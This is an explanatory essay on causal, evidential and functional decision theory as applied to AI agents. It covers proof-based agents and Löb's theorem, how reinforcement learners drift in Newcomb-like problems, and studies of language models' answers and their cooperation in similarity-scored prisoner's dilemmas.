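By Löb's theorem, a proof system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can also prove outright. This is surprising because the "if" statement sounds like something the system should accept for every sentence. For most sentences the theorem does no harm, because the system can't prove the "if" statement in the first place. Here the agent's own code makes the "if" statement easy to prove, since a proof of S would cause the agent to act in a way that makes S true. The agent is therefore guaranteed to find a proof of S if its search limit is high enough, and finding that proof leads it to make S true.

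S is true and its proof is valid, but the agent mistakenly treats "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0" as a description of what would happen if it took the $10. A designer can't fix this by giving the agent better logic or more computing time, and more time makes the agent more likely to find this proof.

An agent that works from a diagram avoids this problem because it never compares the action it is evaluating with what its code will actually do. It sets the node for its act, or for its decision function's output, to "take $10" and reads off a payoff of $10. CDT and FDT agents both get the $10 this way, as long as someone has given them the diagram.

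### Choosing by proof

Researchers still found proof search attractive because it seemed to remove the need for the diagram. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in which the program receives descriptions of the world and of the agent's algorithm, both written as code. It considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it goes through the agent's policies and checks whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that the outcome follows if the algorithm returns that policy. It returns the first policy that passes.

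When the program makes its own choice, it gets the five-and-ten problem right. It starts with the $10 outcome and can easily prove that taking the $10 brings $10. It could go wrong only if it first proved that taking the *$5* brings $10. Taking the $5 brings $5, so that proof would also prove that the program doesn't take the $5. But the program would take the $5 if it found the proof, which would make arithmetic inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. The same kind of argument, which Soares and Fallenstein credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, shows that the program always picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

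The program also handles copies without being told where they are. In Retro Blackmail, a researcher predicts a system's behavior from its original code. The program can prove that if its algorithm returns "refuse", the researcher's model of it also refuses and no blackmail occurs. That is the best outcome on the list, so the program refuses. Against an exact twin, it can prove that if its algorithm returns "cooperate", both cooperate.

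Nobody could run the program as written, because it must know for every sentence whether a proof exists, and no computer can settle that in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they want to define the best choice, not provide a practical algorithm. Also, if there is no proof about any policy, the program returns whichever policy comes first alphabetically. This can easily happen when the world contains other agents that are searching for proofs about the program.

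It can also fail badly when it evaluates an agent other than itself. Suppose the agent is a program that always outputs "Low", and its options are High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that this agent never outputs Medium. Since anything follows from a false assumption, arithmetic also proves that if the agent outputs Medium, it gets 3. If the search checks Medium before High, it reports Medium as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether asking what would happen if such a program "chose" High makes any more sense than asking the same about a rock with "Low" written on it.

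Greater predictive power can hurt the program too. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9 and expects it to adapt. The agent simulates her, predicts that she will write 9, and writes 1. She wins $9 and the agent only $1 because she can't simulate it.

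### When the outcome is uncertain

Most real choices have uncertain outcomes, so there is usually no proof that a policy leads to a particular result. A designer could instead have the agent calculate expected utility conditional on the logical fact that its algorithm returns a given policy. Wei Dai hoped for this approach. But if the agent is certain that its algorithm won't return that policy, the condition has probability zero and the calculation divides by zero.

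A programmer could make the agent slightly unsure of its own output, but the conditional probabilities may then be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays damaged its hardware. Conditional on taking the better act, the agent has probably suffered damage and needs an expensive reset. The better act therefore looks worse, although taking it wouldn't cause any damage.

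Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent that conditions on its act. In the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Demski cites the Troll Bridge problem as the case where conditioning and intervening really give different results. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, 0 if it stays put and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll does so only if the agent crosses and the agent's proof system is inconsistent. In a simple version, the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing brings 10.

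Suppose the agent has proved that crossing brings −10. If it crosses anyway, it must also have proved that crossing brings 10. Its proofs then contradict what it does, so the system is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. So if "crossing brings −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable. The agent doesn't cross, even though, as far as anyone knows, arithmetic is consistent and the bridge is safe. An agent that intervenes on its choice can treat the consistency of arithmetic as unaffected by that choice, so it crosses. Demski says that evidential decision theory (EDT) fails here and that variants of FDT often succeed.

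### Who draws the arrows?

With interventions, the difficult part is drawing the diagram. The FDT agent needs an arrow from its decision function to everything that depends on that function, and to nothing else. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a program that drew these arrows itself would have to start from a detailed physical description of the world, perhaps in terms of molecules, and identify which parts carry out algorithms. It would also have to recognise its own algorithm even if somebody had written it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. Researchers had managed something a little like this, but only in restricted settings.

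Exact copies of the agent are easier to handle than opponents that only resemble it. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma copies the agent's move 80 percent of the time and makes the opposite move otherwise. A person can see that the diagram needs one arrow to the opponent from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. But an opponent might use its own rough model of the agent and never refer to the agent's code. Nobody has a general method for working out how such an opponent's move would change if the agent's algorithm chose differently.

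In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there may be no correct way to place the arrows. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it puts a minus sign in front of exactly those answers that ours shows without one. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign's meaning is reversed there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm they run depends on how people interpret their outputs. If he is right, there is no fact about whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

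Defenders reply that FDT doesn't need the two algorithms to be the same. Anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other will show. If 2 + 2 were 5, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5. Both displays depend on the same sum, so FDT's graph has an arrow from the sum to each display. This seems a good answer for the calculators, because the translation between them is so simple. But it leaves open how complicated a translation may be. Almost any physical process could count as running almost any algorithm if the scheme for reading its states were complicated enough, so a program needs a rule that excludes such schemes.

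Some defenders of FDT concede that nobody has precisely defined similarity between algorithms, but still expect the intuitive notion to matter for good decisions. They add that the lack of a definition is a problem for anyone who wants to hard-code FDT into an AI system.

A reader of the *MIRI/OP exchange* suggests that the link between two agents' decisions depends on how the agent models the others, and isn't an objective fact. In his example, a small election, every voter has the same chance of choosing a certain candidate, and that chance is equally likely to be 60 or 40 percent. An agent that votes for her should raise the probability of the 60 percent case from 0.5 to 0.6. With nine other voters, it then expects 4.68 of them to vote for her, compared with 4.32 if it votes against her. A program could easily calculate this. But the answer would be the same if the voters were tossing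 weighted coins, and FDT is supposed to ignore correlations that don't come from shared reasoning.

### A predictor that only sorts people

Neal's statistical predictor contains no model of the agent, so the designer must decide whether the diagram should have an arrow from the agent's decision function to the forecast. Suppose the forecasts are right 77 percent of the time. If the arrow is included and accounts for the whole correlation between decision and forecast, one-boxing is worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000. Without the arrow, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

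Neal thinks FDT could recommend taking either one box or both, and that both answers are awkward for its defenders. If FDT agents take both boxes, they end up as poor as CDT agents, so the argument that FDT succeeds where its rivals fail no longer holds. If they take one box, they must imagine that earlier players would also have chosen differently, which he calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical". He thinks CDT itself recommends one-boxing when the predictor uses a conscious simulation, so he isn't sure FDT does better in any case between these two.

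The hypothetical is less far-fetched for software. A predictor of a new AI model may have collected its data from earlier releases that share much of the model's design and training, so the old and new models' choices may well depend on similar reasoning. But the designer still has to say how much of the correlation comes from that shared reasoning, and FDT as published gives her no way to calculate it.

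### One diagram for three theories

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* doesn't supply the missing rule, but it makes clearer where the rule is needed. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary node has a second node for the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, meaning what it would do for each thing it might observe. For Newcomb's problem, the arrows are:

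- decision rule → decision
- decision rule → mechanism behind the prediction → prediction
- decision and prediction → payoff

If D is the decision, R the decision rule, U the utility and Obs what the agent has observed, the three theories become three questions about this graph:

EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]

FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

An EDT agent treats its decision as evidence about its rule, and so about the prediction. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision. An FDT agent instead sets the rule itself, which changes both the decision and the prediction. The FDT formula has no "Obs" because the paper treats FDT as updateless.

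In this graph, a causal agent that chose rules instead of acts would also take one box. The twin prisoner's dilemma, where two agents run the same source code, shows why something beyond physical causation is needed. "Changing my rule" could mean changing what the code compiles to on one machine, which leaves the twin alone, or changing what it compiles to everywhere, which changes the twin as well. An FDT agent uses a graph of the second kind, which the paper calls a logical-causal model, while a CDT agent uses one of the first kind.

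The paper then combines the three theories with the choice of whether to update on observations:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperates |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defects |
| FDT that updates | One box | Two boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defects |
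| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |

The graphs also help a programmer avoid problems that make no sense. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and somebody specifies that the predictor accurately forecasts the agent's decision. An agent could make every forecast wrong by following the rule "take one box only if the million is missing". The paper's remedy is to let the forecast depend on the agent's rule, for example on what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

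How an agent could learn a logical-causal model remains an open question. For EDT, an experimenter can watch similar agents and record what they do and what they get. For CDT, she can assign acts to similar agents at random, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignments. For FDT, nobody can yet describe a suitable experiment, even in principle. If two agents are exact copies, a designer could change the code in both machines at once and compare the payoffs, but she wouldn't learn how an independently designed agent depends on hers.

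The paper suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only observed correlations and differs from FDT mainly in cases that some philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. That would make it attractive to a designer. But it works by conditioning, so a program that reasons in detail about its own code could still run into zero probabilities and the Troll Bridge problem.

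### What a causal agent needs

CDT isn't a finished program either. Its diagram must show the agent's act as a single node, though many transistors produce that act. Soares and Fallenstein ask how such a diagram could represent an agent that may overheat if it thinks too hard, or one that runs on several machines at once. It may not even be clear where the agent ends. In a 2002 experiment, a genetic algorithm meant to evolve an oscillating circuit instead produced one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A model that treated the tracks as background would have missed what the system was doing.

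A deterministic CDT agent also imagines acts that it can't perform, given its code and its situation. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if this is an objection to FDT, it is equally an objection to CDT. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out a difference in how much users of each theory can check. An experimenter can make a machine press a different button and see what happens, but she can't make a function return a different value on the same inputs, because a machine that did so would be computing another function.

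The gap was still open in 2026. In August, nine years after Yudkowsky and Soares published the formula, Neal could still treat FDT's advice about his predictor as undecided. A month earlier, one writer on LessWrong had proposed reframing the whole family of theories as "commitment theory", and another had called for an end to decision theory without metaphysics. The 2025 defence of FDT assumes a shared decision procedure, but a working program would have to determine whether the procedure is shared.

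Soares and Fallenstein considered what to do if nobody solves the problem before capable systems arrive. Designers might have the system work out which decision theory people would have wanted with more time to think. But the system would need some way to make decisions in the meantime, and its designers would have to trust it to answer the question well. Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure that people understood decision theory well enough even for this.

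## Do trained AI systems follow either theory?

Developers don't write a decision theory into most current AI systems. They train a system by rewarding some of its outputs more than others, and how it makes choices is largely a by-product. Training doesn't reliably produce agents that follow either causal decision theory (CDT) or functional decision theory (FDT). Simple learning programs can gradually learn to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but the same program learns to take one box if the predictor works slightly differently. Large language models mostly say they would take one box, and many cooperate with an opponent that supposedly resembles them. Some cooperate even when the only resemblance is between random sequences of coin tosses.

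### The overseer's theory or the agent's

In Oesterheld's 2019 model of training, an overseer scores each action, and the agent picks the action it expects to score highest. The overseer may be a person or a program that computes rewards. The scores are meant to reflect how much good an action does, so the overseer has to estimate the action's expected value. The agent also has to estimate an expected value when it predicts its score. Each can use evidential or causal reasoning, so the system may contain two conflicting decision theories.

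Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the standard prizes and a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. If the overseer waits to see how much money the agent has made and scores it on that amount, her own decision theory makes no difference. A CDT agent takes both boxes because it expects $1,000 more from doing so, while an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) takes one.

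Now suppose the money goes into a fund that the overseer can't see, and she knows only which boxes the agent took. If she calculates in the evidential way, she gives these scores:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who calculates causally scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing. The agent's action directly causes its score, so CDT and EDT agents agree about which action will score higher. Both kinds of agent take both boxes if the overseer calculates causally and one box if she calculates evidentially.

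The general argument is short. Let R be the score, U the utility the overseer cares about and O what she observes. If O tells her enough about the outcome, then

E[U | a, O] = E[U | do(a), O] = E[U | O]

so it doesn't matter how she treats the action a. The agent can't expect her extra evidence to move her estimate in any particular direction, so its forecast of the score equals its own forecast of U. That forecast is E[U | a] for an EDT agent and E[U | do(a)] for a CDT agent. If she sees only the action, then E[R | a] = E[R | do(a)], and the agent's theory no longer matters.

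An overseer who believes in CDT must therefore either give scores she thinks are inaccurate or accept an agent that chooses in a way she thinks is wrong. Once the agent has taken both boxes, she agrees that the opaque box was probably empty, so the evidential estimate is the most accurate measure of what the agent earned. But scoring the agent by that estimate encourages it to take one box.

Oesterheld concludes that a developer who wants an agent to act on its overseer's decision theory should have the overseer score actions before seeing their results. This makes the scores less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the action and its results, her theory and the agent's need to match.

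His analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and is known to follow CDT or EDT. It leaves out copies of an agent, whose choices match without one causing the other, though he expects similar results if the causal diagram includes a node for the shared computation. He leaves open which theory, if any, describes how real learning programs maximise reward.

### What trial and error leads to

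In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied that question for a common type of learning program, in environments where the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as on its action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. One of their examples is a self-driving car. If a company tried careful driving on randomly chosen days, other drivers wouldn't know which days those were, and careful driving would probably look good. But once people learn that a type of car is always careful, some cut it off, and its journeys take longer.

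Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. The clear box is worth 5, and the opaque box is worth 10 if it is full. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability π, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability π. The average rewards are:

One-boxing: 10π

Two-boxing: 10π + 5

The policy as a whole: π × 10π + (1 − π) × (10π + 5) = 5 + 5π

An agent earns 10 if it always takes one box and 5 if it always takes both. But whatever its current policy, it earns 5 more on average when it takes both boxes than when it takes one.

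A value-based learner keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries the others. Suppose it starts out taking one box almost every time. When it tries taking both, it earns more, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and both estimates fall, but the estimate for taking both stays 5 higher. The learner can end up earning 5 a round instead of nearly 10.

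Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action the agent takes under it is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes. The learner can therefore pass the causal theorists' ratifiability test without representing causes at all.

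A learner that stops experimenting early can keep taking one box, because it never discovers that two-boxing earns more. The predictor's method matters too. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, she forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way she fails to foresee. If she is right 90 percent of the time and the prizes are the same, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6, so the learner settles on one box. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) found that unmodified learners in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned whatever had the highest expected reward. It suggested investigating techniques from CDT for situations where this is undesirable.

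In both cases, the learner averages the rewards that followed each action. If the predictor forecasts the act, this average is the value EDT assigns. If she forecasts only the policy's probabilities, the act is a random draw that carries no further information about her forecast, and the average is the value CDT assigns. Bell and colleagues think the second case is more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. But someone who also had the starting value of its random-number generator could forecast the act itself, and the learner would then take one box, as in the first case.

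A learner could also keep one running estimate for each whole policy, and would then find that always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work on learners of this kind usually found that they converge to the option EDT ranks highest. Evolution also selects among whole programs, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* has FDT agents compete directly with agents that follow other theories. But a programmer had already written each theory into its agents, so the contest can't show which theory would emerge from training.

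Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Bell and colleagues left these methods for later work. In their simplest form, policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it received more reward than the alternatives under the current policy, so agents trained this way should also drift towards taking both boxes when the predictor forecasts the policy.

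### Learners that never settle

A learner might not settle on any policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. One standard learner can't settle on that policy because it always takes the action it currently rates highest, apart from a small share of random experiments. It favors one city until enough deaths have lowered its estimate of that city's value, and then it switches to the other.

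Other learners choose higher-rated actions more often and strengthen this preference over time. In a variant where going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 even if Death is there, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In simulations, these learners reliably settled on that policy if they strengthened their preference slowly enough.

Learners don't always settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a case with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. A learner close to that policy moves away from it, and they proved that it never settles. They suspect the same happens in a rock-paper-scissors game where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning and the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does. In their simulations, one type of learner kept switching between moves in increasingly long cycles.

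If a system keeps learning after release, a developer who tests it during one of these cycles may see it favour a move it later abandons. All of these results are for simple learners, and Bell and colleagues think most real situations depend only partly on the agent's policy.

### An agent that already knows the predictor's rule

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built and tested an agent that avoids the drift towards taking both boxes by comparing policies. The agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. When it has no good grounds for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome across them.

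In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the probability that it forecasts one-boxing is

q = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent's average reward is 10q + (1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is 10 × (2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. The best policy is therefore to always take one box above that accuracy and to always take both below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns the same.

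In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the infra-Bayesian agent consistently chose the best policy, taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above the threshold and both boxes whenever it was below. The paper claims that this agent outperforms those following classical decision theories, but its simulations of Newcomb's problem included no other agent. It only argues that a CDT agent would take both boxes at any accuracy, and that an EDT agent would take one box but "for a different reason".

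Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on its policy, so it didn't learn to take one box either. Because the agent had no uncertainty about the rule, its worst-case expected value was the same as the ordinary expected value. The agent succeeds because it compares whole policies using a correct model, and an FDT agent would also need such a model.

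The paper does compare learners in another experiment, which has no predictor. The agent chooses between two slot machines, and in dangerous worlds the better-paying one occasionally loses the agent 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were dangerous, the catastrophe rate was 65 percent for an ordinary Bayesian learner that began 99 percent sure its world was safe, and 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. But when 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell 39.6 short of the best possible play, while a Bayesian learner with accurate expectations fell only 0.4 short.

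### Agents that predict themselves

An agent could also come to cooperate with its copies by learning to predict its own behaviour. Most learning agents model only the world outside them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an idealised agent whose hypotheses cover the whole universe, including the agent. It predicts what it will do next as well as what it will see. Cooperation follows in four steps:

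1. The agent considers every universe that a computer program could describe, and gives the simpler ones a higher starting probability.
2. A universe with two agents running the same program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. The agent therefore starts out expecting other agents to resemble it to some degree.
3. Its own action is then evidence of what similar agents will do.
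4. It chooses the action that leads it to expect the best result, given that it takes that action. This is how EDT chooses, and against an exact twin it leads to cooperation.

A small example shows how much resemblance is enough. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays each side 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and where a lone defector gets 3 and the other side 0. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability s that the other side runs the same program, and otherwise expects it to cooperate half the time. The expected payoffs are:

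Cooperate: 2s + (1 − s) × 1 = 1 + s

Defect: 1s + (1 − s) × 2 = 2 − s

So the agent cooperates if s is above one half.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that such agents approach a stable pattern of play in which each does nearly as well as it can, judged by its own beliefs about how similar the others are. The proof requires the true universe to be among each agent's hypotheses, which is hard to arrange when the universe contains other equally complicated agents that are predicting that agent in return. They meet this requirement with "reflective oracles", mathematical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A real system could only approximate such an oracle.

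The paper nevertheless considers current language models practical relatives of these agents, because they first learn to predict text and their own actions are also text. Developers then usually use the predictive model only as a starting point for further training that rewards good outputs. Learning to predict itself could lead a model to treat its choice as evidence about similar agents, whereas learning from rewards could teach it to take whichever action earns more reward under its current policy.

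### What language models say

Researchers can ask a language model what it would do. In 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for this purpose. The set is now called DTBench and has grown to 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test understanding and have objectively correct answers, and 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box.

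Models that are better at the first kind of question tend to give answers closer to EDT on the second. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) credits this finding to Oesterheld's group and notes that the AI company Anthropic reported the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. A later analysis found a correlation of 0.97 between capability and rejecting CDT's answers among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 across all models tested.

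Nobody knows why models' views vary with their capability. More capable models may have worked out the right answer, or they may have read more text from forums such as LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. Other suggestions are that companies train models on each other's outputs or in games with other agents. The researchers also considered whether all models share the same leaning and the more capable ones apply it more consistently. But when they compared models that understood a particular scenario equally well, general capability still predicted the models' views.

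EDT and FDT agree on most of the questions, so a model that is closer to EDT isn't necessarily further from FDT. In a discussion of the post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Emery Cooper, a co-author of the dataset, went through 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so the model usually departed from both theories.

Cooper left out another 16 questions because they are poor evidence of what a model believes. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that her learning program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, although someone who rejects CDT might also think no warning is necessary.

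When researchers ask models to name a theory, recent ones usually choose FDT or a close relative. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 answers out of 100. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test by jacktlab, found that none of the models cited FDT by name when they explained why they would take one box. Some reasoned in a similar way, and others explicitly preferred EDT. Another informal test, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, reports that models also choose to smoke in the smoking lesion case. FDT recommends both answers, but the post notes that models might also give them because they learned the most common answer to each puzzle from their training text.

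The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. In one informal test on Newcomb's problem, the best-known problem in the field, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the usual way, and one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think for itself. A model's answer may therefore depend partly on whether it treats the question as asking for philosophers' opinion or its own.

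### Do models cooperate with opponents like themselves?

A model's choices in a game are somewhat better evidence than its opinions. In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and collected ten responses for each decision. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With the scores, the models behaved like this:

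| Model | What it did as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Switched more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, then fell back to zero |
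| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at between 60 and 80 percent similarity. With only ten responses per decision, individual figures are rough. For example, seven cooperative choices out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 93 percent. But the difference between models that always defect and models that always cooperate is much too large to be chance.

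The models' written reasoning suggests that most weren't cooperating out of kindness. Kundu and colleagues had another model check the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising the player's own payoff was important throughout, and concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. As the similarity scores rose, up to 96 percent of responses used the argument that similar reasoners will make the same choice. Even at 100 percent similarity, GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a CDT agent, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence.

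Many of the cooperating models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turned this into a formal rule. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b and will otherwise keep its current strategy. With the payoffs in the example above, an agent that switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 2b instead of 1, so switching is better if b is above one half. The models needed a higher score than this before they cooperated fully, but they responded to changes in the payoffs much as the rule predicts.

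This looks like EDT, but other results in the study don't fit any of the theories. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the scores came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, difficult exam questions and a personality test, but the source made little difference. Two of the ten were random sequences of die rolls and coin tosses, which are no evidence of how another player will choose. EDT and FDT agents would both ignore a score like that, but Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as it rose. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised it as noise. Even so, when the score reached 100 percent, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

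Claude Haiku 4.5 also stopped behaving oddly at high similarity scores once the prompt gave a source, and it cooperated at high rates when the score was 60 percent or higher. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable. The mere suggestion of similarity may therefore cause some of the cooperation.

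In another part of the study, the similarity scores came from the models' actual answers, and pairs of models played each other. When the scores measured how often two models agreed on the difficult exam questions, they were low, and the models nearly always defected. Their average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection gives each model 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2. When each model instead judged the similarity by reading the other's answers and explanations to the same questions, the average rose to 1.62. The payoffs were higher because the models thought they were more alike than their answers showed, a mistake an opponent could exploit.

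In a separate 2026 study that Kundu and colleagues cite, models were told only whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Their cooperation depended on whether they expected to share the other player's reasoning, not on whether both players were the same model. This is closer to what FDT recommends, because two players with the same model name can still run different computations.

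### From answers to conduct

In all of these tests, the boxes, prison sentences and payoffs exist only in a prompt, so a model that says it would leave $1,000 behind loses nothing. As jacktlab points out, the reasons a model gives may not be its real reasons, so researchers would have to check whether it behaves like an FDT agent across many problems. A model may be repeating a well-known argument that has little effect on what it does when running software or negotiating a contract.

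Real copies also differ from the twins in the puzzles. Two instances of one model usually have different instructions and documents in their inputs, and both normally choose their words partly at random. Each may have little information about the other. A model could favour cooperating with an exact twin and still have no settled view about how similar another instance must be for the same reasoning to apply.

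A better test would give several instances of a model a task where cooperating has real consequences, such as checking each other's work for a reward. The task shouldn't mention boxes, twins or decision theory. Researchers could vary whether the other party is another instance, a different model or a simple script, and compare each model's behavior with its stated answers. To tell FDT from EDT, they would need cases where the two theories recommend different actions, such as XOR Blackmail, where an EDT agent pays and an FDT agent refuses.

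These results may not hold after further training. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6 with rewards in environments that resembled the twin prisoner's dilemma, then gave it the 130 attitude questions again. Before the training, it had objected to CDT mostly out of sympathy for FDT and updateless decision theory (UDT). Afterwards, 24 answers had moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 had moved the other way. Most answers didn't change, but the shift was in the direction suggested by Bell and colleagues' results for simpler learners. Nobody instructed the model to prefer CDT, so developers who train a model in games against its own copies may change its decision theory without intending to.

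## Are there options besides these two?

A designer who rejects two-boxing has options besides timeless decision theory and functional decision theory. An agent that follows evidential decision theory also takes one box, and so do agents that choose whole policies by ordinary causal reasoning. The designer could also keep causal decision theory but change what the agent wants or limit what it thinks about. Or she could ask the AI to work out the right theory.

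The second half of the dilemma is that if the case for two boxes isn't compelling, we should build a one-boxer, such as a TDT agent. This inference has two gaps. First, a weak argument can have a true conclusion, so someone who finds the case for two boxes unconvincing may still be unsure which choice is right. Second, an agent can take one box for several different reasons. Lukeprog and crazy88 allowed for other one-boxing rules when they recommended TDT "or something like it", but rules that agree about Newcomb's problem can disagree about much else.

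### The smoking lesion

EDT is the obvious alternative. It needs only conditional probabilities, so its designer doesn't have to explain what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares still reject it, and the traditional reason for doing so comes from the smoking lesion problem, which is similar to the gum case.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking, and it also gives 99 percent of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1 percent of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. An agent that can't tell whether it has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. Suppose that people with the lesion smoke and people without it don't. An EDT agent then calculates:

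Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Smoke: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

These calculations are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so the agent refrains for the same reason that it takes one box. But refraining doesn't remove the lesion. A CDT agent smokes and, whether or not it has the lesion, is $1,000 better off than if it had refrained.

Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. Yudkowsky argued that the two cases differ even by a CDT agent's standards. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if offered it before the predictor examined the agent, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would turn down a binding commitment never to smoke, even if offered before any cancer had spread, because that would do nothing for its health. An FDT agent takes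 one box without needing such an offer, and it smokes for the same reason that it would chew the gum.

Evidentialists can reply, as in the gum case, that the agent already feels its craving. This reply, called the tickle defence, goes back to the philosopher Ellery Eells. It has the same drawback here, since an EDT agent that reasons this way may also take both boxes.

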